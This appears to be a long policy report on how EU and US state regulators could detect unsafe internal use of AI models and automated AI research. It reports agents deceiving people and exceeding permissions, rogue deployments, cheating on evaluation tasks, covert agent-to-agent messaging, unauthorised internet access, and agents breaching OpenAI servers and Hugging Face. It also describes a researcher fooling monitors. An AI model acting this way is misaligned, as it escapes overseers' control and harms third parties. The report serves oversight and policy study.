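The earliest signal is the notice that Article 52 requires a provider to send when a model will pass the compute threshold for systemic risk. In the Commission's view, this notice can be due before the main training run begins, when there is no finished model to use. The notice covers training compute but not how staff will use the model, and the provider does not have to send another if it later removes the model's safeguards or gives it new tools.

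The AI Office could still use the notice to time its questions. If it knows that a very large model is in training, it can schedule questions about internal use for the month when training should end. But the notice depends on the company's own calculations. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

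Under Measure 1.1 of the Code of Practice, a company that has signed the Code must also state in its safety framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions.

The AI Office could use these forecasts to decide when to start asking about automated AI research, but signatories define the risk tiers themselves. One company might set a tier for models that can do the work of a research team and predict reaching it by spring. Another might define all its tiers in terms of weapons and cyberattacks, and could then automate its research without having forecast it. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta as of May 2026, does not have to give the office a forecast.

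Companies file serious-incident reports after something has gone wrong. The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Kwon and Casper note that this duty applies throughout a model's lifecycle, even if the company never releases the model.

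Those deadlines are short, but they run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a five-day deadline is of little use if the company takes three months to notice the breach. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that companies sometimes don't seem to know what their own agents are doing, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

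The record of incident reporting in 2026 is mixed. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about that month's incidents before the public found out, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November, Virkkunen was saying that the Commission had received reports but had learned of some incidents from the press. Some of those may not have met the Code's definition of a serious incident, in which case the companies broke no rule by not reporting them. Either way, the Commission had not learned from individual reports how many incidents there were.

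The scientific panel can give the AI Office a reason to investigate that does not come from the company. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can lead to an evaluation of the model. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as one with systemic risk, which places heavier duties on the provider.

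The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows panel members to start work on an alert without a request from the Commission. A simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must then approve the alert. Getting that many members to agree could take weeks, especially when the evidence is thin.

The panel will probably have little evidence about internal use. Its members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence, so they do not see the companies' logs. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to request information from a company, with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The experts must therefore explain why they need information about a company's internal models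 before they have seen any of it, which is a mild form of Kwon and Casper's circle.

Three panel members can also ask for a hearing with outsiders to gather evidence. But the panel must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so an engineer would be unwise to use one to disclose secret information.

The panel may nevertheless be the EU's best chance of noticing fast automated research, because its members follow the field closely and do not have to wait for an accident. They could infer it from public evidence, such as shorter intervals between a company's models or the company's claims about its productivity. Charlotte Stix, first author on the Apollo Research report on internal use, is a member. According to the European Commission, at a special meeting on 9 October 2026 the panel discussed loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement,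 in which AI systems help build better ones. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work that autumn mention no alert.

The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its staff spot signs that models were evading human oversight. These specialists might recognise a warning in a technical report that an official would miss, though they too would mostly rely on what companies publish or hand over.

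Complaints from downstream companies come last, because those companies normally see a model only after its release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. A complaint about a released model could therefore lead to scrutiny of the unreleased model that trained or tested it, but only if the office thought to ask about that model.

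### Signals that reach the states

New York's registration requirement is meant to help the state know which companies to ask. According to Kwon and Casper, who describe the law as it stood in January 2026, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so the state must work out for itself which companies the law covers.

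A register does little to answer the circularity argument, because it names only companies with revenues above $500 million, and few of those are obscure. An obscure laboratory with a very large model and no customers would not have to register. A listed company's registration could be almost two years old by the time it mattered, and it would not show which models the company's staff were using.

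The states' deadlines for incident reports, like the EU's, start only when the developer notices the incident. The states also define incidents more narrowly, so developers have to report fewer of them. If an agent broke into another company's servers and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have to report it to the AI Office, if the AI Act covered the model, but might not have to report it to California.

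The internal-use summary is the only signal in either state that does not depend on an accident happening first. It is also the only one that comes at regular intervals, so it is possible to estimate how often it would arrive in time.

### The chance that a summary arrives before release

Suppose summaries are due every three months, and a developer uses each new model internally for exactly two months before releasing it. If internal use starts on a random date, the next summary is equally likely to be due at any time in the following three months. The chance that it is due in the first two months, before the release, is two in three.

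In any other case, the chance that a summary falls due before release is the length of internal use divided by the interval between summaries. Once internal use lasts as long as the interval, at least one summary is certain to fall due.

A summary due before the model's release comes due, on average, one month after staff begin using the model and one month before release. An official who needed a month to read it, question the company and act would finish before release only if the summary came due in the first month of internal use, which has a one in three chance of happening.

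SB 53 lets a developer propose another "reasonable" schedule. A yearly summary probably would not count as reasonable, but a developer might propose one every six months. The table shows how much the schedule would matter for a model used internally for two months.

| Interval between summaries | Chance that one falls due before release | Chance that it leaves at least a month to act |
|---|---|---|
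| 3 months | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| 6 months | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| 12 months | 1 in 6 | 1 in 12 |

These figures are optimistic. They hold only if the developer files on time, has already assessed the new model's risks, and describes the model in the summary in enough detail to worry someone. They also depend on Cal OES reading the summary promptly, which SB 53 does not require.

The random starting date is another generous assumption. A developer that always began internal use just after filing a summary could release each model before the next summary was due. This could happen unintentionally if the company planned its filings and launches around the same financial quarters.

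A model is much more likely to be in use on a due date for the quarterly summary if the company uses it internally for longer. A model that the company never releases will reach a due date on average six weeks after staff begin using it. The summary is therefore least reliable for a developer that moves quickly from training to release, as one would expect of a company that had automated much of its research.

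### Whistleblowers

An employee can alert a regulator on the day she sees a problem, and may bring documents. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, with monthly updates on how the company is investigating them. But Kwon and Casper note that SB 53's protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an ordinary engineer who notices that someone has switched off a monitor. They found no whistleblower provisions in New York's law as it stood in January 2026. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* lists a confidential whistleblower tool among the EU reporting channels available when enforcement began in August. Under any of these arrangements, the employee has to recognise that what she has seen matters legally and then risk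 her career to report it. Unsafe use gives her something definite to report, such as an agent with permissions that the company's framework forbids. If AI has simply taken over most of her team's experiments, she may know this firsthand and still see no violation to report.

### The Commission's first requests for information

The Commission used its new power within a month of receiving it. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to a Commission spokesman. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, possibly because Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

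The requests came in two sets, one about safety and security and the other about copyright and training data. Virkkunen said that about ten companies received the safety set and about 20 the copyright set, TVN24 reported. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) and Mondaq both say that the copyright set alone went to more than 30. Virkkunen's figures are more likely to be right, because the Commission gave more than 30 as the total for all the companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. By her count, only about a third of the companies had to answer questions about safety.

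The Commission at first declined to name any of them. In early October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received binding requests, along with several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

It is less clear whether every leading developer received a request. Nemko Digital, citing Virkkunen's interview with the news outlet Euractiv, says the requests left out some providers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. By 14 October she was saying that requests had gone to all major AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. The Commission may have sent more in the meantime, or she may have been speaking loosely. The difference matters to the idea of routinely questioning every developer, because a company that is good at informal talks might otherwise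 avoid a formal request and the threat of a fine for misleading answers.

#### What the Commission asked

The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. On security, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Nemko Digital adds that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked what access outside evaluators get and what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations.

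None of the public accounts mentions a question about how companies use unreleased models in their own work, or how much of their research is now done by AI. The question about containment comes closest, since it could apply to an internal research agent as well as to a model under test. The question about monitoring, as Virkkunen and others have described it, concerns models already on the market. A company could apparently answer every question truthfully without mentioning that an unreleased model was running its experiments. The requests may cover more than the public descriptions do.

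#### The follow-up in November

By 9 November all the companies had replied and the AI Office was still analysing their answers, according to DN. On 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in the previous months. Virkkunen said the Commission had seen individual incident reports but lacked an overall picture.

The new questions were much more specific. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says they asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether any of these breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. Members of the scientific panel had contributed questions. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were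 becoming technically harder to monitor.

A full answer about containment would cover an internal research agent that had escaped, even if it had done no damage, but not one that stayed contained and did a year's research in two months. The AI Office is at least aware of that possibility. According to Uuk, it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to one of the Act's advisory bodies on 16 November. Asking a particular company how much of its research it has automated would go further than being aware of an industry-wide trend.

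The Commission sent its specific questions almost four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July. If a developer had begun using a model internally on the day of the attack and released it two months later, the model would have been on sale for about seven weeks when the Commission sent those questions. However, the Commission had no enforcement powers until 2 August, and it had been talking to both companies throughout. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin, both had also voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The case was unusually easy to spot because the attack had become public in July.

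#### No evaluation announced

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. The word seems to refer to the requests for information. On 9 November, Virkkunen said such requests always come first and investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

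The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November refers to the AI Office's "first enforcement actions" but mentions no evaluation of a model. That month, the groups behind the open letter were still urging the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission therefore seems not to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 by the end of November.

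The Commission may not have been ready to test a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September it was still working on its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The behavior of those companies' agents over the summer was a good reason to finish the environments first.

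## What documents and model tests can show about internal use

The AI Office's staff will be able to measure a frontier model's capabilities once the office's secure testing environments are ready. They will need other evidence, most of it held by the developer, to find out how the developer uses the model.

### Capability, use and pace

A regulator investigating an AI company would want to know what its best model can do, how the company uses that model, and how quickly AI is taking over the company's research. Each question requires different evidence.

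| What the regulator wants to know | Evidence | Would testing the model answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do | Tests | Yes, directly |
| Use: what the company has it do, and under what controls | Permissions, activity logs, incident records, staff accounts | Only if testers can also see internal records |
| Pace: how fast AI is automating the research | The share of work AI does, the allocation of computing power, the rate at which models improve | Only if testers can also see internal records covering a long enough period |

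If the careless and fast-moving hypothetical developers described earlier had trained identical models, the AI Office's testers would get the same scores from both. They would learn that the model could delete audit logs and design experiments, but not that it had deleted logs at one company and designed experiments at the other.

If tests show that a model fails at nearly every research task that takes a person more than an hour, its developer has probably not handed its research over to that model. A high score proves less, because a developer can have a very capable model and still leave the research to people.

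Testers could learn more from an evaluation if they had the same access as employees, because they might see which tools an internal agent can call and which actions need a person's approval. They would still need the agent's logs to find out what it had already done, and a developer could argue that access for testing a model does not cover searching old records. The Commission would do better to demand the logs separately under Article 91.

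The nonprofit evaluator METR separates the evidence in a similar way. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to separate guidance on analysing a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. All three concern the developer's operations, and METR lists its evaluations of individual models separately.

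### Model Reports and state summaries

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. This description should cover a helpful-only version available only to employees.

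Measure 7.3 requires the developer to explain its risk analysis, describe the evaluations behind it and provide samples of inputs and outputs from those evaluations. The developer must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. If a company intended to let its agents design the next round of training, the plan should appear in that outline.

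These descriptions can be brief. A developer could probably satisfy much of Measure 7.1 by stating that its researchers use the model to write code and run experiments. Neither measure requires the developer to state what share of the research is now done by AI, or to attach an agent's logs.

A Model Report contains more evidence than a state internal-use summary, which can give the conclusion of a risk assessment without the tests behind it. An AI Office official could look at the sample outputs in a Model Report and decide that the test was too easy, while a Cal OES official might have only the developer's statement that the risk was low.

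The state summary has the advantage that it normally comes every three months and covers models the company never intends to sell. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report when it places the model on the market, so the report on a new model comes too late to reveal unsafe use before release. Reports on older models may be more useful, because signatories must update those on their most capable models at least every six months, and an update could describe how a released model was helping to build its successor.

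An accurate summary can also leave out what a regulator most needs. The commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic produced in August 2026. Publicly, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close to two the estimate was.

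Outsiders who see the underlying evidence can also disagree with the company's conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

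According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report also relied on private test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. An official who received only the conclusion would not have known about the survey and so could not have criticised it.

### METR's assessment of four companies

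METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after an exercise in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessors had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared unpublished information, including how they used the models internally.

The assessors looked into "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. They concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. The agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active company investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

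The assessors judged capability using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. They found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

To learn how the agents behaved, the assessors collected incidents from public reports, their own tests and the companies, some of which reported privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, the assessors knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. They gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's propensity to misbehave.

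A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, though they normally have access to a model's written reasoning. With that access, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool them.

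That experiment illustrates what inside access adds. An accurate written description of the monitoring might not have mentioned that a person could switch it off fairly easily, and testing the model alone would have produced no information about the monitors.

The four companies took part voluntarily, and the assessors depended on them for much of the evidence. For example, the assessors relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A monitor that reads this reasoning is of little use if the reasoning is misleading. METR had no power to demand records or penalise false answers. The findings describe the companies as they were about two months before publication and do not cover developers that did not take part.

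METR nevertheless argues that periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to assess the risk of misaligned models than the current practice of assessing each model at release. This is almost certainly right for internal use, because a company may change an agent's permissions many times between releases, and assessments tied to releases would never cover a model that the company used only internally.

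### How much access evaluators usually get

Few evaluators get access like this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three things that an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then describe three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, "black-box" access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. They receive minimal information about how the company built and tested it.
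- With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, train it further on their own data, and read a substantial description of the company's tests and safeguards.
- With "white-box" access, they can inspect and change the model's internal states, and they receive comprehensive information, including full reports of the company's own evaluations.

Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also increases the risk that the evaluator will leak something valuable or work out how the company built the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, recording what evaluators do and holding the most sensitive reviews on site.

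The Code of Practice tells signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their three levels of access, with best practice as the lowest. On their reading, a signatory could in some cases meet the Code's standard by giving evaluators black-box access and very little information. They suggest that this might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk, but not a model whose abilities had increased sharply.

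Evaluators also often have too little time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities because they must rely on existing tests and cannot fix and rerun the ones that fail. Longer evaluations take more of the developer's staff time and may delay a launch. The model may also change so much in those 20 days that the evaluators test a substantially different version from the one the company sells.

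That last problem is worse for internal use because a developer may change a model every few days while its staff are using it. The evaluators could ask for snapshots from different dates, which Charnock and colleagues include under black-box access. But besides the test results, they would still need a record of which snapshot the staff had used and for what.

Most of the information that Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to receive describes the model's training data, tests and safeguards, but some is also relevant to internal use. Even at their lowest level of disclosure, a company would share the model's permissions and tools and list the types of incident it tracks. At the highest, it might explain which employees can use which versions. Charnock and colleagues had in mind evaluations of dangerous capabilities before a release, but if the AI Office asked for the same information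 about an internal research agent, it would get a fair description of how the company had set the agent up.

### The limits of current tests

The AI Office might reasonably start by testing whether a model could do a researcher's job. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, because the tasks were too easy for the best models.

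Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives an example of how uncertain model tests can be. METR estimated how long a task, measured in hours of human work, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete. The confidence interval for the model, which was released in February 2026, ran from 5 hours to 66, or from just over half a working day to more than a working week. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

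A regulator interested in automated research would care most about tasks lasting weeks or months, which also take the most work to turn into tests. Someone has to write each task, establish how long a skilled person needs for it and check the answer. METR found that agents had cheated on some of the long tasks they had apparently completed, so the checking has to be careful. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes good behaviour in an evaluation weaker evidence than good behaviour in the company's ordinary logs.

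These limits affect reassuring results more than alarming ones. Testers who saw a model complete a month-long research project would know that it could, but a failure might only mean that they gave it the wrong tools or too little time, or that the model underperformed.

### Measuring how fast research is accelerating

Even a good capability test would not show how much a company's AI research and development had sped up. The best public attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessors worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they received data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

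They began with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Infobae, the company's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The assessors then looked for causes. They were confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. Their best guess, which they considered very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Researchers at the company told them that AI still contributed mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously. An outsider with only the benchmark scores could not have separated the effect of AI from that of more computing power or better ideas.

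The headline figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a small news site, says the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the assessors analysed the data. When they included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Infobae reports that, overall, METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

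Employees gave a very different answer in informal polls. Those who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The assessors treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a faster engineer does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. Counting lines of code can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic itself said that an eightfold increase in lines of code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, The Decoder reported.

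Controlled experiments should be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some software developers declined to join a trial or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and might have had to do it without AI. Others now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on a single task is no longer very informative.

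#### The models that outsiders could not see

METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in Anthropic's published documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks that interpretation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

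This makes the scientific panel's task harder, because its members would mostly have to infer from public evidence whether research is being automated. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, calls increasingly automated research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". Outsiders may have the least data about the period when research speeds up.

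The delay can last months. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models in July and two more by October, so it had held the oldest for at least three months when METR published on 5 November. If staff began using that model as soon as training ended, at least one quarterly summary would have been due in California by then, but Anthropic would not have had to include how fast its research was going.

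#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR was able to publish its highest-level conclusions, but it says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a better argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a regulator.

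Full access would not have settled everything. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were uncertain about it. A regulator could use such evidence to decide where to look next, but would find it much harder to prove in court, against a company's own experts, that research had sped up by a particular amount.

### Metrics that a regulator could request

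A regulator can notice a change without repeating METR's whole exercise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated a company's research and whether people can still oversee it. The paper describes four as promising for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. The table also includes three metrics that the paper recommends companies track for themselves.

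| Metric | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Whether people still choose the direction of the research | Staff have to judge AI's influence, and may understate it |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether agents sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | The company counts only the attempts it detects |
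| Distribution of computing power | Whether the company is running more AI for its own work | Companies need a way to classify what each job is for |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether the company is replacing labour with machines | The share also rises if chips become more expensive |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without a person's approval | Companies must collect permissions from many teams and keep the list current |
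| Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Numbers may stay high until automation is nearly complete |

No single number would be enough to detect unsafe internal use. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company in which AI takes a larger part in important decisions while defects in AI-generated work also increase. Either trend alone might have an innocent explanation, but both together would be a good reason to investigate.

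The metrics also need a baseline. If a company told the AI Office that compute made up 70 per cent of its research spending, the office could conclude very little from that figure alone. If the share had been 50 per cent six months earlier and the number of researchers had since fallen, the office would have reason to ask whether AI was doing work that researchers used to do.

Permission lists and records of subversion incidents are the most useful evidence of unsafe use. The Commission could request both under Article 91 without much difficulty, because a provider can hardly show that it is reducing the risks from an agent without knowing what the agent may do and whether it has misbehaved. A permission list is also fairly easy to verify, since testers with an employee's access could try a forbidden action and see whether the system blocks it.

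The Commission would find it harder to justify questions about the pace of research, which it must also connect to a duty in the Act. Chan and colleagues suggest a connection through the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Faster research produces more code, experiments and decisions for people to check. If a provider relies on human review to reduce systemic risk, the Commission could ask how much AI-produced work there is per reviewer and whether that ratio has changed. It would also learn a good deal about automation from the answer.

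California's attorney general could subpoena existing permission settings, incident logs and accounts, and question researchers about how they spend their time. New York's new office might use its rule-making power to require some of these metrics with each internal-use summary.

Developers will probably object to sharing the most informative figures. Chan and colleagues rate information about high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, and information about subversion incidents as moderately to highly sensitive. They suggest that governments might receive industry-wide totals instead, but totals would not identify a company that had let its agents start training runs without approval.

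A company also calculates these numbers itself. It could classify an agent's work as product testing, or define subversion so narrowly that nothing qualified. The regulator would need staff to check some figures against the records behind them.

### Who would do the work

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much effort such an assessment takes. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved around 15 interviews. The work addressed one question at one company, which had invited the assessors in.

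The Commission sent its safety questions to about ten companies. Assessing all ten in the same depth once a year would take about six people working full time, assuming each works 46 weeks a year. Assessing them every quarter would take about 24. These estimates cover only the pace of research, and a company that resisted would take longer to assess. Covering permissions, incidents and model testing would require more people.

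Christoph describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced. The unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and few independent evaluators are qualified to help it. He contrasts this with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which had a larger staff and years of experience from competition cases. The Digital Omnibus has since added to the AI Office's work.

Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter on verification, has recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. A team of that size could regularly assess every leading developer and still have most of its staff free for other work. But 2030 is far off compared with the few months a developer may use a model before releasing it.

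The Commission can fill part of the shortage with outside specialists and has already hired some, including METR. However, the best-qualified organisations often depend on the companies they assess. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment for its work but receives access and tokens (credit for running models) from AI companies. Uuk wanted the Commission's independence rules to cover arrangements for computing access as well as formal contracts.

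The state offices need far fewer people if they only read what developers send. Ten companies filing every quarter would produce 40 internal-use summaries a year, which one diligent official could read. To check even a few summaries against company records, either state would need specialists who can read an agent's logs and recognise a bad test, and it would have to compete for them with the Commission, METR and the developers. New York may find it easier than California to pay these specialists, because it can charge large developers for its office's costs.

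## How the two arrangements fare against the events of 2026

In 2026 several developers admitted that their models had acted without permission during training, in tests or while staff were using them. Anthropic and OpenAI also made claims about how much of their research AI now does. These events are a practical test of whether the AI Office or the states could have detected unsafe internal use or fast automated research.

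The dates limit what the comparison can prove. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025, but most of the incidents happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. SB 53 was in force throughout, whereas the RAISE Act was not, so its effect on any of these cases is hypothetical.

### Who noticed the incidents, and when

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

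In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models with some safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells, and the other was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents running on the research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Warning signs had appeared in training runs two months earlier.

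| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal software server | Incident responders, who take the server offline and tell its maker the next day |
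| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI connects the attack with its tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and the police, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | Everyone |

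The victim therefore noticed the attack before the developer did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing whose agent was responsible. Commission officials later said OpenAI had told them before it told the public, which means they knew by 21 July.

About six and a half weeks passed between the May observation and the first break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

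Information also spread poorly within the company. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. A law that requires a company to report what it knows is less effective when that knowledge has not reached the people who would file the report.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Three investigators spent six days on the company's premises, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), under the same title.

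OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators could look back only as far as 26 June, which excluded the warnings in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence only about the agents, and a regulator would also need good evidence about the company. City & State PA (2026) reported that the state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August did ask it to preserve records of how it discovered the attack.

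#### Anthropic's three breaches

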